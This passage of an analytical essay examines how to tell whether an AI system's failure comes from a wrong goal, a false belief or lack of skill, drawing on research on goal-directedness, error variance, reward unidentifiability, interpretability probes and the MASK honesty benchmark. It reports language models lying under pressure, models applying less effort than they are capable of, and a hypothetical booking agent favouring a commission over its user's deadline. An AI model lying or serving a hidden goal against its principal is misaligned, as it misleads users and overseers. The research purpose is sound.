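Neither definition has a good place for a system that could do the task, doesn't do it, and pursues nothing else instead. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure how far a model uses the abilities it has for the goal it has been given. Their formula is

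GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is the model's average score on a task, E[R_π₀] is the average score from random choices, and max E[R_π*] is the best average score possible with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities has a goal-directedness of 1, even if those abilities are poor. If random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, full use of the model's abilities would build one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

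It is hard to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers added the errors from this test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, then ran 10,000 simulations of which pair a model with those errors would choose.

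They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks with three, four or five blocks, repeating each setting 30 times. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take several measurements, but it took no more and built a tower that was not the best available.

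Several other explanations seem less likely. Performance did not drop merely because the conversation had grown longer. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when it had nothing else to do, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its measured skill allowed.

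Everitt and colleagues state some assumptions behind the measure. The model has to understand how the parts of the task fit together, or a lack of planning will look like a lack of effort. The small tasks must also demand less persistence than the large one. A low score doesn't identify what competes with the stated goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage it from measuring a block ten times. In that case a learned preference for brevity, itself a kind of rival goal, would explain the missing effort. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out models trained to reason at length, which tended to invent the environment's replies. The scores therefore describe an older generation of systems.

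*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also guards against mistaking a lack of skill for indifference to the goal, by running standard capability tests on an agent before changing its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected it.

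Unused skill matters for the comparison with law because the duty of care requires diligence as well as competence. A surveyor who takes only one measurement, knowing that one is too few, is careless, not unskilled. The hasty tower-builder resembles that surveyor more than the sphere agent with the upside-down view does.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The coin-ignoring agent ran to the right on level after level. A system that has merely lost its way might do something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this contrast to ask whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

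error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance is how much its responses differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. They ran each question or task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every run.

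Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain why errors are less consistent after longer reasoning. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split runs on the same question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Model size had no such regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Averaging suits quiz questions better than actions such as booking a flight, which may be impossible to undo.

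Bias does not by itself show that a model has a different goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as easily as from a wrong goal. For example, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question makes perfectly consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers took as a sign that networks learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies that the smallest networks missed the target because they were too weak to reach it.

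The arithmetic supports this objection. The programming tasks use checks that a program either passes or fails. If a system passes one such check in a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error gives p, so error-incoherence for a single check equals the success rate. A travel system that met the deadline in 30 of 100 repeated bookings would score 0.3, whatever went wrong in the other 70. Multiple-choice questions are more informative because an evaluator can see whether a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer.

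High variance in behaviour doesn't rule out purpose either. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so a perfect player would look incoherent. Another commenter defended the general idea. A capable system with a fixed wrong goal usually has no reason to vary its behaviour, as the coin experiment shows, so erratic failures should count as some evidence against such a goal. That seems right, as long as varying its behaviour gives the system no advantage.

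The effect of longer reasoning is also disputed. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of argument can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. The greater spread of answers would then come from the questions, and comparing long and short runs on the same question wouldn't remove it.

One of the researchers accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the text overstated what the results meant for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that inconsistent errors increase on long tasks, and that these errors don't vary consistently with model intelligence. They add that the method needs a clearly defined right answer, which makes it hard to apply to open-ended or hidden goals. For diagnosis, the measure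 is best used as a first sorting of failures, because erratic errors make a stable wrong goal less likely but consistent errors don't show whether there is one.

Erratic errors also need to be sorted by cause. According to the post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a model may lose track of information it received earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the key information just before the decision, then giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. Errors that remain after both changes would point to the model's values. The author expects lost information to be the most common cause but reports no experiment, so the proposal is useful mainly as a procedure to try.

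### Replaying the late booking

These methods suggest how to investigate the £80 flight. The provider can repeat the booking with one detail changed and compare the result with what each possible cause predicts. The predictions below assume that only one cause is at work, that the commission stays with the 21:00 flight whatever its price, and that the added flight pays none:

| Change | System that reads times three hours early | System that seeks the lowest price | System that favours the commission |
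|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only when the £80 flight lands | Answers 18:00 | Answers 21:00 | Answers 21:00 |
| State every arrival in the user's local time | Books £120 flight | Books £80 flight | Books £80 flight |
| Add a £70 flight that arrives at 23:00 | Books £80 flight | Books £70 flight | Books £80 flight |
| Raise the 21:00 flight to £130 | Books £120 flight | Books £120 flight | Books £130 flight |

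The first change tests a skill on its own, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks. A system that gives the right landing time in this test but uses the wrong one when booking has a skill it fails to apply. The second change is a form of quick tuning. If it fixes the problem, the system could respect a deadline once it had the times right. The £70 flight is the most useful test of a price-seeking goal, because a system that misreads the clock should still reject a flight that appears to arrive at 20:00. Raising the price of the late flight makes the cheapest fare the best one again, as it was in training, so the result can't be used to distinguish a price-seeker from a system that misreads the time.

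The provider should run each version many times, since a single booking might be a fluke. In some runs, it should also repeat the deadline just before the purchase, in case the system loses track of it. Even a full set of results could not show whether the fourth possible cause was present, that the system noted the deadline and booked the flight anyway, because a system that seeks the lowest price would make the same bookings either way.

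## Why some failures cannot be classified from behaviour

Replaying the £80 booking with one detail changed can rule out some explanations, but others may fit every result. More testing can help if two goals call for different actions in a situation nobody has tried yet. But a system that pursues one goal skilfully can also behave exactly like a system that pursues another goal badly, and then no further observation of their behaviour will distinguish them.

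### Goals that a new situation can separate

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, but usually many reward functions fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of them express the same preferences in different units. An agent with reward R makes the same choices as one with reward αR + c, where α is any positive number and c any constant, just as prices in pence rank flights in the same order as prices in pounds. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. No experiment removes it, but it does little harm, because the agents would behave alike everywhere. The term also covers a reward that is equal in all states, which is consistent with any behaviour.

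Experimental unidentifiability occurs when goals really differ but have not yet led to different behaviour. In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that adds no steps. An observer can find out which is true by adding walls to the grid. One arrangement of walls shows that y attracts the agent. Another shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

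An observer with complete control over the environment needs few experiments to learn how an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first offer the agent choices between pairs of states until they have found the best and the worst. For every other state s, they then offer a choice between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the agent is indifferent when the value of s is 1 − α. Each of these experiments halves the remaining uncertainty for all the states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest.

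Langosco and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind on the agent that ignored the moved coin. The agent might have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the right-hand end. They made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there. This is strong evidence that its goal was not to reach the wall.

Amin and Singh's method works only if the agent acts optimally for its own reward in every environment. Someone diagnosing a failure cannot assume this, because they are also trying to find out whether the system stayed competent when its environment changed.

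### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They have human beings in mind, but their argument applies to any policy. They define a planner as a function

p: 𝓡 → Π

where 𝓡 is the set of possible reward functions and Π the set of possible policies. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy. It covers everything that lies between wanting something and acting, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

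Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every possible state, so further observation would add nothing. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Results like this are called "no free lunch" theorems because they show that a method cannot succeed without assumptions about the problem.

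Three of the compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and the £80 booking can illustrate them:

| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward for the late £80 flight | Reward for the punctual £120 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, rewarded for whatever it does | Highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed planner, empty goal | Always the £80 flight | 0 | 0 |
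| Inverted planner, inverted goal | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 |

All three book the £80 flight. For a complete policy π, the first row's reward becomes a function R_π that equals 1 when the agent does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. A planner that always takes the most rewarding action then reproduces π exactly. The last row negates both the planner and the reward, and the two negations cancel.

Because of this ambiguity, a helper who acts on a guess about the goal could do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss as regret, the reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best one available. For any policy the helper adopts, some reward function that fits everything the helper has seen gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

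### Why simplicity does not pick the true pair

Nobody would seriously describe a travel system as a perfect planner with a passion for doing whatever it does. The usual way to dismiss such explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

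1. Any compatible pair yields the policy at almost no extra cost, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. The policy can therefore be at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Each degenerate pair follows from the policy with a few more lines of code, so it is also close to the simplest.
3. A sensible pair has to contain much more. For a human, it must specify every bias and its strength, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

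If all three steps hold, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not fix this. Limiting the complexity of the goal alone or of the planner alone does not fix it either, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part.

Step 3 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple theory. These are good reasons to think the sensible pair is complex, but they do not show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If the brain worked by combining that planner with that reward, the sensible pair might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to contain it.

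That reply does little to rule out the inverted pair. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which takes only a couple of extra symbols to write down. A system that wants its user to arrive on time but reliably picks the worst flight for that purpose is almost exactly as simple as a system that wants its user to be late and is good at arranging it. One might be slightly simpler, but a difference that small can depend on the programming language used to describe them.

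### What people add when they judge

People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they express beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be the case without a further premise.

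The published tests for goal misgeneralization also rely on such assumptions. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular model for calculating how probable a path τ is for an agent with reward R. In this model, p_agt(τ | R) is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so an agent is more likely to take a path that brings more reward. This assumption is sensible, but it excludes the inverted planner before anyone looks at the data. Shah and colleagues test whether a system can do the task after quick tuning, which assumes that the tuning uncovers a skill the system already had instead of teaching it a new one.

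Asking the system for an explanation also requires an assumption. If the travel system answers that it overlooked the deadline, that answer is another output of the same policy. It is evidence of an oversight only if we already assume that the system's reports about itself tend to be true.

### A wrong goal or a false belief

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent holds one unlikely pair of cards. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a large sum and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Her call is rational under either explanation, because the opposite goals are paired with opposite beliefs about his cards. One could watch her play when she knows his cards, but interpreting her behaviour would still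 require assumptions about how people act on what they know.

The agent's behaviour in the coin experiment can also be explained by a mistaken belief instead of a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues say the agent ran past the moved coin because it had the wrong goal. But when they introduce the problem, they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which would ordinarily be a failure of skill.

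Suppose an investigator considers two accounts. In one, the agent wants to reach the right-hand end. In the other, it wants the coin but recognises a coin only beside the end wall. The investigator gives the first account a prior probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and thinks that either would make the agent run past the moved coin with probability 0.95. After seeing it do so, the probability that it wants the right-hand end is

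(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6

The observation has not changed the investigator's opinion, and a thousand more runs in similar levels would not change it either, because every run multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number.

A third possibility is that the agent wants the coin and can recognise it, but falsely believes that it is at the right-hand end, where it always was in training. An investigator might assign prior probabilities of 0.6 to wanting to reach the right-hand end, 0.25 to poor recognition and 0.15 to the false belief. If the observed behaviour again has a probability of 0.95 under each account, observing it also leaves these three probabilities unchanged.

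A different test could still separate these particular accounts. The investigator could put a coin beside a wall at the left-hand end, and an agent that recognises coins beside any end wall should turn back for it. If the agent runs right anyway, a defender of the recognition account can say that the agent recognises coins only beside a right-hand wall. Each such revision makes the account more contrived, and a reasonable investigator will trust it less. But that distrust depends on the investigator's normative assumption about what a plausible failure looks like.

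The redescription works for goals in general. Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_o b(o | a) R(o)

where b(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome o is if it does a, and R(o) is how much it values that outcome. Take any observed action, and any R that ranks some outcomes above others. If the agent believes that this action will bring about the best outcome and that every other action will bring about the worst, it will choose the observed action. The intended goal can therefore explain any behaviour at all, provided that one is free to choose the agent's beliefs.

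Often an ordinary belief is enough. A travel system whose goal is to find the lowest price makes the same bookings as one whose goal is to give users what they want, but which believes that all users want the lowest price. In the earlier notation, the first system has the goal R′, and the second has the goal R but believes R is the same as R′. As long as that belief stays fixed, both systems will choose the same flight from any list. Because an agent's task is to serve its principal, we can redescribe almost any wrong goal as a mistake about what the principal wants.

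A capability failure can also be described as a goal failure. A system that misreads flight arrival times as three hours earlier than they are will book the same flights as one that reads them correctly but aims to arrive no more than three hours after the deadline. If the system also gives the wrong time when asked when a flight lands, describing this as a goal failure requires adding a further goal of misreporting arrival times. That description would still fit the behaviour, though few people would find it attractive.

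The comparison with law depends on whether an error is honest. A human agent who sincerely thinks that the client cares only about price has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one. An agent who knows about the client's deadline and still puts a low price first looks disloyal. If both agents could have made the same bookings, a record of the bookings cannot show which of them did. Calling the failure "goal misgeneralization" doesn't settle the matter, because the term, as Shah and colleagues use it, can correctly describe a system that is honestly mistaken about its user, if it has beliefs at all.

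*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* limits how far a wrong goal can be redescribed as a false belief. To prove the lemma that training can produce an agent with a different objective, the paper constructs an agent whose model of the environment is correct about everything but the objective. Under the paper's definitions, an agent that remains capable across all the changes it might meet almost certainly has such a model. A wrong goal therefore doesn't have to rest on a false belief about coins, walls or arrival times. But the result doesn't rule out a false belief about what the principal wants, because the model may be wrong about the objective, and that belief matters most in the travel case.

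### Whether choosing a goal is itself a skill

If selecting and checking goals takes skill, a wrong goal might be a failure of skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) provides some evidence for this view. The thesis studies agents that plan by imagining future states, called targets, and trying to reach them. Some targets are impossible. In one game, an agent that already has a sword may aim for a state in which it has a shield but no sword, because it saw that state in an earlier playthrough where it found the shield first. Agents commonly treat such targets as reachable and behave erratically while pursuing them.

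Zhao adds a component that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from its present state s to a target g. The component learns by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the state that follows s. The estimate is 0 when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends before it does. Zhao trains the component on targets that the agent has experienced in other episodes and on those it imagines, including impossible ones, so that it learns to give the impossible ones very high estimates. The agent can then reject them. Various kinds of planning agent performed significantly better with this addition.

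According to Zhao, better estimates reduce both goal and capability misgeneralization. The agent adopts fewer bad targets, and judging a target requires it to understand what it can do. The two categories overlap here because a single faulty estimate can make an agent pursue the wrong target and leave it unable to recover when it gets stuck.

But Zhao's targets are intermediate goals. The new component checks whether the agent can reach a target, and it has no information about whether anyone wants the agent to go there. A travel system that seeks the lowest price could judge perfectly which flights it can book and still choose the one that arrives at 21:00. The objection succeeds for intermediate goals, where choosing badly is a planning error. For a system's final goal, it succeeds only if the system is trying to work out what its principal wants, because then a wrong answer is a failure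 of understanding. The bookings don't show whether the system is trying to do that.

### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

A system can learn the right idea and extend it wrongly to new cases, as the term "misgeneralization" suggests. For example, a system trained to make people happy might have a concept of happiness that matches the human one in everyday situations but departs from it in extreme ones, so that it ends up drugging people. Another system might never have had such a concept, only several unrelated goals that happened to add up to pleasing behaviour in training and no longer do so once circumstances change. Saying that this second system misgeneralized the concept of happiness would be like saying that humans misgeneralized the concept of genetic fitness when they invented contraception, even though their ancestors were not pursuing that concept.

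The usual defence of the word "misgeneralization" is that it describes behaviour. During training, an observer could predict what the coin agent would do by supposing that it wanted the coin. After the coin moved, that assumption no longer predicted the agent's behaviour, but a different one did. An image classifier that has learned to label dogs as huskies when there is snow in the picture fails in much the same way, and we can say that it generalized wrongly without claiming to know what concepts it has. The "mis" presupposes a correct way to generalize, which the mandate supplies. Where there is no mandate on the point, as with the gem and the red line, it is fair to say only that the system generalized in one way rather than another.

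The defence justifies keeping the term but weakens the comparison with law. The term covers a slightly wrong concept, an accidental balance of several goals and a false belief about the user, so applying it to a system does not establish whether the system resembles a disloyal agent or a confused one. It also leaves open whether the system has a single goal. If the system's behaviour comes from many competing tendencies, then "planner" and "reward" are an observer's way of dividing up the policy, and no division has to be the correct one.

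### How much realistic assumptions help

An engineer may object that real systems usually choose better options over worse ones. This assumption rules out most of the absurd explanations, such as a system that reliably picks the option it values least. A common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after the action, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. Under this model, the agent's errors show how much more it values one option than another. If β is 1 and a system books the £80 flight in 88% of trials and the £120 flight in 12%, the difference in value is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If it always booked the same flight, its choices would show only which flight it preferred.

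*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms that such models help. Under Boltzmann rationality and a related standard model, little ambiguity about the reward function remains if one uses the inferred reward in the environment where the behaviour took place. More ambiguity remains if one assumes perfect rationality. In new environments, none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the desired behaviour. This exception matters for misgeneralization, which by definition appears after the environment has changed.

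The standard models are also very sensitive to some kinds of error, such as a wrong value for the discount factor γ. This is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step the agent has to wait. In Amin and Singh's grid, if the agent chooses y at 4 steps over x at 11, y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x. An observer who assumes γ is 0.8 will conclude that y is worth at least 21% of x, and one who assumes 0.9 will conclude that it is worth at least 48%. An observer who assumes too high a γ may therefore mistake impatience for a strong liking for y.

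That example is mild. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny mistake about the discount factor γ, or about how actions change the environment, can produce a large error in the inferred reward. On their measure of the distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, the error can reach about 0.5, where the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. They add that it is often hard to determine afterwards which discount factor produced a given policy. They also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors under the standard models, but that proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and they accept that such agents are unlikely. These are all worst-case results, so they are a reason to check an inferred goal carefully but don't show that every inference will be far off.

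Investigators can also learn how a system behaves instead of assuming it. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a method that learns an agent's habits from demonstrations. In one test, an agent on a 9-by-9 grid could be heading for either of two squares, and it consistently preferred some of the equally short routes over others. The first few steps are equally good for both squares, so a method that treats all the best routes as equally likely can't use them to identify where the agent is going. Learning the agent's habits makes it possible to identify the goal from those steps.

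*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further by training a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it predicts the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour can be clumsy, biased or even a gesture, and nobody has to describe the planner. The paper proves that, given enough data, the predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows. In simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards well from demonstrations that were far from optimal.

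This is probably the best practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the examples with known rewards provide information that observation alone cannot. The guarantee holds only if the behaviour being studied comes from the same distribution as the examples, which is doubtful for a system that has failed in an unfamiliar setting. And if two goals lead to identical behaviour, the best possible prediction reflects only how common each goal was in the examples, just as the investigator of the coin agent ended up with the original 0.6. To use the method on a trained AI system, someone would also need a collection of similar systems whose goals they knew. Knowing the training reward isn't enough, because the hundred agents trained on the same yellow line had learned different goals.

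## Looking for evidence inside the system and in what it knew

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, but an investigator who accepts a few modest assumptions can still make progress. The easiest step is to design a test for which the rival accounts predict different behaviour. The investigator can then check what the network computes before it acts, which requires access to its internal workings, and what it knew, which requires some trust in its answers.

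### Changing one feature at a time

The investigator of the coin agent was left with a probability of 0.6 that it wants the right-hand end and 0.4 that it wants the coin but recognises one only beside the end wall. Suppose the investigator now builds a level in which a coin stands beside a wall partway through, a little off the agent's path. An agent that wants the end has no reason to turn aside, so the investigator expects it to run on with probability 0.9. An agent that needs a wall in order to recognise a coin now has one, so the probability of its running on is only 0.2. If the agent runs on, the probability that it wants the end becomes

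(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.87

The gain depends on the investigator's guesses. If an agent that wants the coin could easily miss one off its path, the probability of running past it might be 0.6 under the recognition account, and the resulting probability would be only 0.69.

This test does not rule out the false-belief account, because an agent convinced that the coin is at the right-hand end will also run on with probability 0.9. With the earlier three-way split of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the probabilities become 0.74 for wanting the end, 0.07 for poor recognition and 0.19 for the false belief. Poor recognition is now unlikely, but wanting the end is still exactly four times as likely as the false belief. To tell those two apart, the investigator would have to let the agent see that the right-hand end is empty and watch whether it turns back.

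Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen, and tested each pair 100 times.

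Nothing in the training had taught these agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score and assuming that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ again turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, the odds multiply. An agent that prefers a red cross to a blue ring by 4 to 1, and the blue ring to a black diamond by 7 to 3, should prefer the red cross to the black diamond by 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest. The agents had fairly consistent preferences that their training had never asked for.

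Those preferences also reflected earlier training. Most of the agents had learned to find one object and then, in a second stage, another. They still valued features of the first object even when the second stage never rewarded those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. A company that trained its travel system first on bargain hunters and later on business travellers should keep the records of both stages, because the system may still favour the lowest price.

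Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It tracks a few hidden variables and adjusts them in the direction that would have earned more reward. After being fitted to data from similar agents, it predicted well even for types of training that were not in that data. A model like this could give an investigator a better starting point than a guessed 0.6. But it will not transfer easily. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually chose the yellow gem.

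Removing a feature from a test can be as informative as adding one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids written as text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves led towards the key. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key.

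The key clearly attracted the model. The model might have learned to value keys, or it might have inferred that a key in the grid must be there for a reason. A human player who wanted only to reach the goal could make the second mistake.

### Reading values and maps inside the network

Langosco and colleagues trained the coin agent with a method that has two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. To measure directly whether the coin affected the critic's estimate, the researchers averaged the estimate over 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

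This is evidence against the recognition account, because an agent that recognises coins beside the end wall should at least register one there. But the evidence concerns the critic, and the actor had learned something different. In the levels with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always stood in training. An actor that sought the states the critic valued most would have stopped there or come back, but this agent always ran on through the wall. The same trained system had therefore learned two proxies for the coin, with the critic valuing reaching the wall and the actor going right.

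An investigator who read only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values. The permeable wall also makes the false-belief account less likely, because an agent that wanted the coin and expected it beside the end wall would have had a reason to stop and look, and this one didn't. The account isn't ruled out, since the agent could have expected the coin to be further right.

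Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside the part of the cheese-maze network that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. The researchers gave it about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distances from the decision point to the cheese in a straight line and along the path.

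The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the length of the path. Since the agent has to walk along the path, this suggests that it pursues the cheese when the cheese looks close. No single goal therefore explains the network's behaviour in every maze, and "it wants the corner" is wrong in most of them.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high activations moved with the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, without retraining,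 also often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

They could only partly control the agent. Some places were hard to steer it to, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Even so, the results make poor recognition an unlikely general explanation for this agent's trips to the corner, because the network contains information about where the cheese is, and that information influences the agent's moves. The experiments don't establish that the information was equally clear in every maze where the agent went to the corner.

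Language models have no such grid, so researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict a fact from the activations. In the key experiments, probes on GPT-OSS-20B recovered a rough map of the grid the agent moved through, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map.

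An investigator can judge a move against the map decoded from the model's activations as well as against the real grid. If the move is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, the model was mistaken about the grid. If it is wrong on both, bad planning or a different goal becomes more likely. A probe run only after the model has written out its reasoning could miss something the model represented earlier. The model's activations held more about the layout and the longer plan before the reasoning, and mostly concerned the next move afterwards.

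A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. For the travel system, an investigator would first check whether the 18:00 deadline is present in the activations when the system chooses a flight. If it is, the investigator would replace those activations with the ones for a 22:00 deadline. If the system booked the £120 flight in some runs before the replacement and books it just as often afterwards, it probably isn't using the deadline. A company that rents its model through another firm's interface usually can't run this test because it has no access to the activations.

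### Testing what the system knew

The law distinguishes an honest mistake from a knowing one, which suggests asking the system what it takes to be true in a setting where it has no reason to distort its answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test built on this idea. The test is meant to separate honesty from accuracy, because common tests of truthfulness give a model a better score simply for knowing more.

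Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model a neutral question three times and, if the answer is yes or no, add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. In a separate conversation, the researchers pressure the model to say something false, for example by having it draft a press statement, and record its statement, S. The model is inaccurate if B differs from the truth, and it lies if S differs from B and it intends someone to accept S.

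Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the leading models was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because they often avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. This resembles the difference between capabilities and goals, since models that knew more were not more likely to say what they knew.

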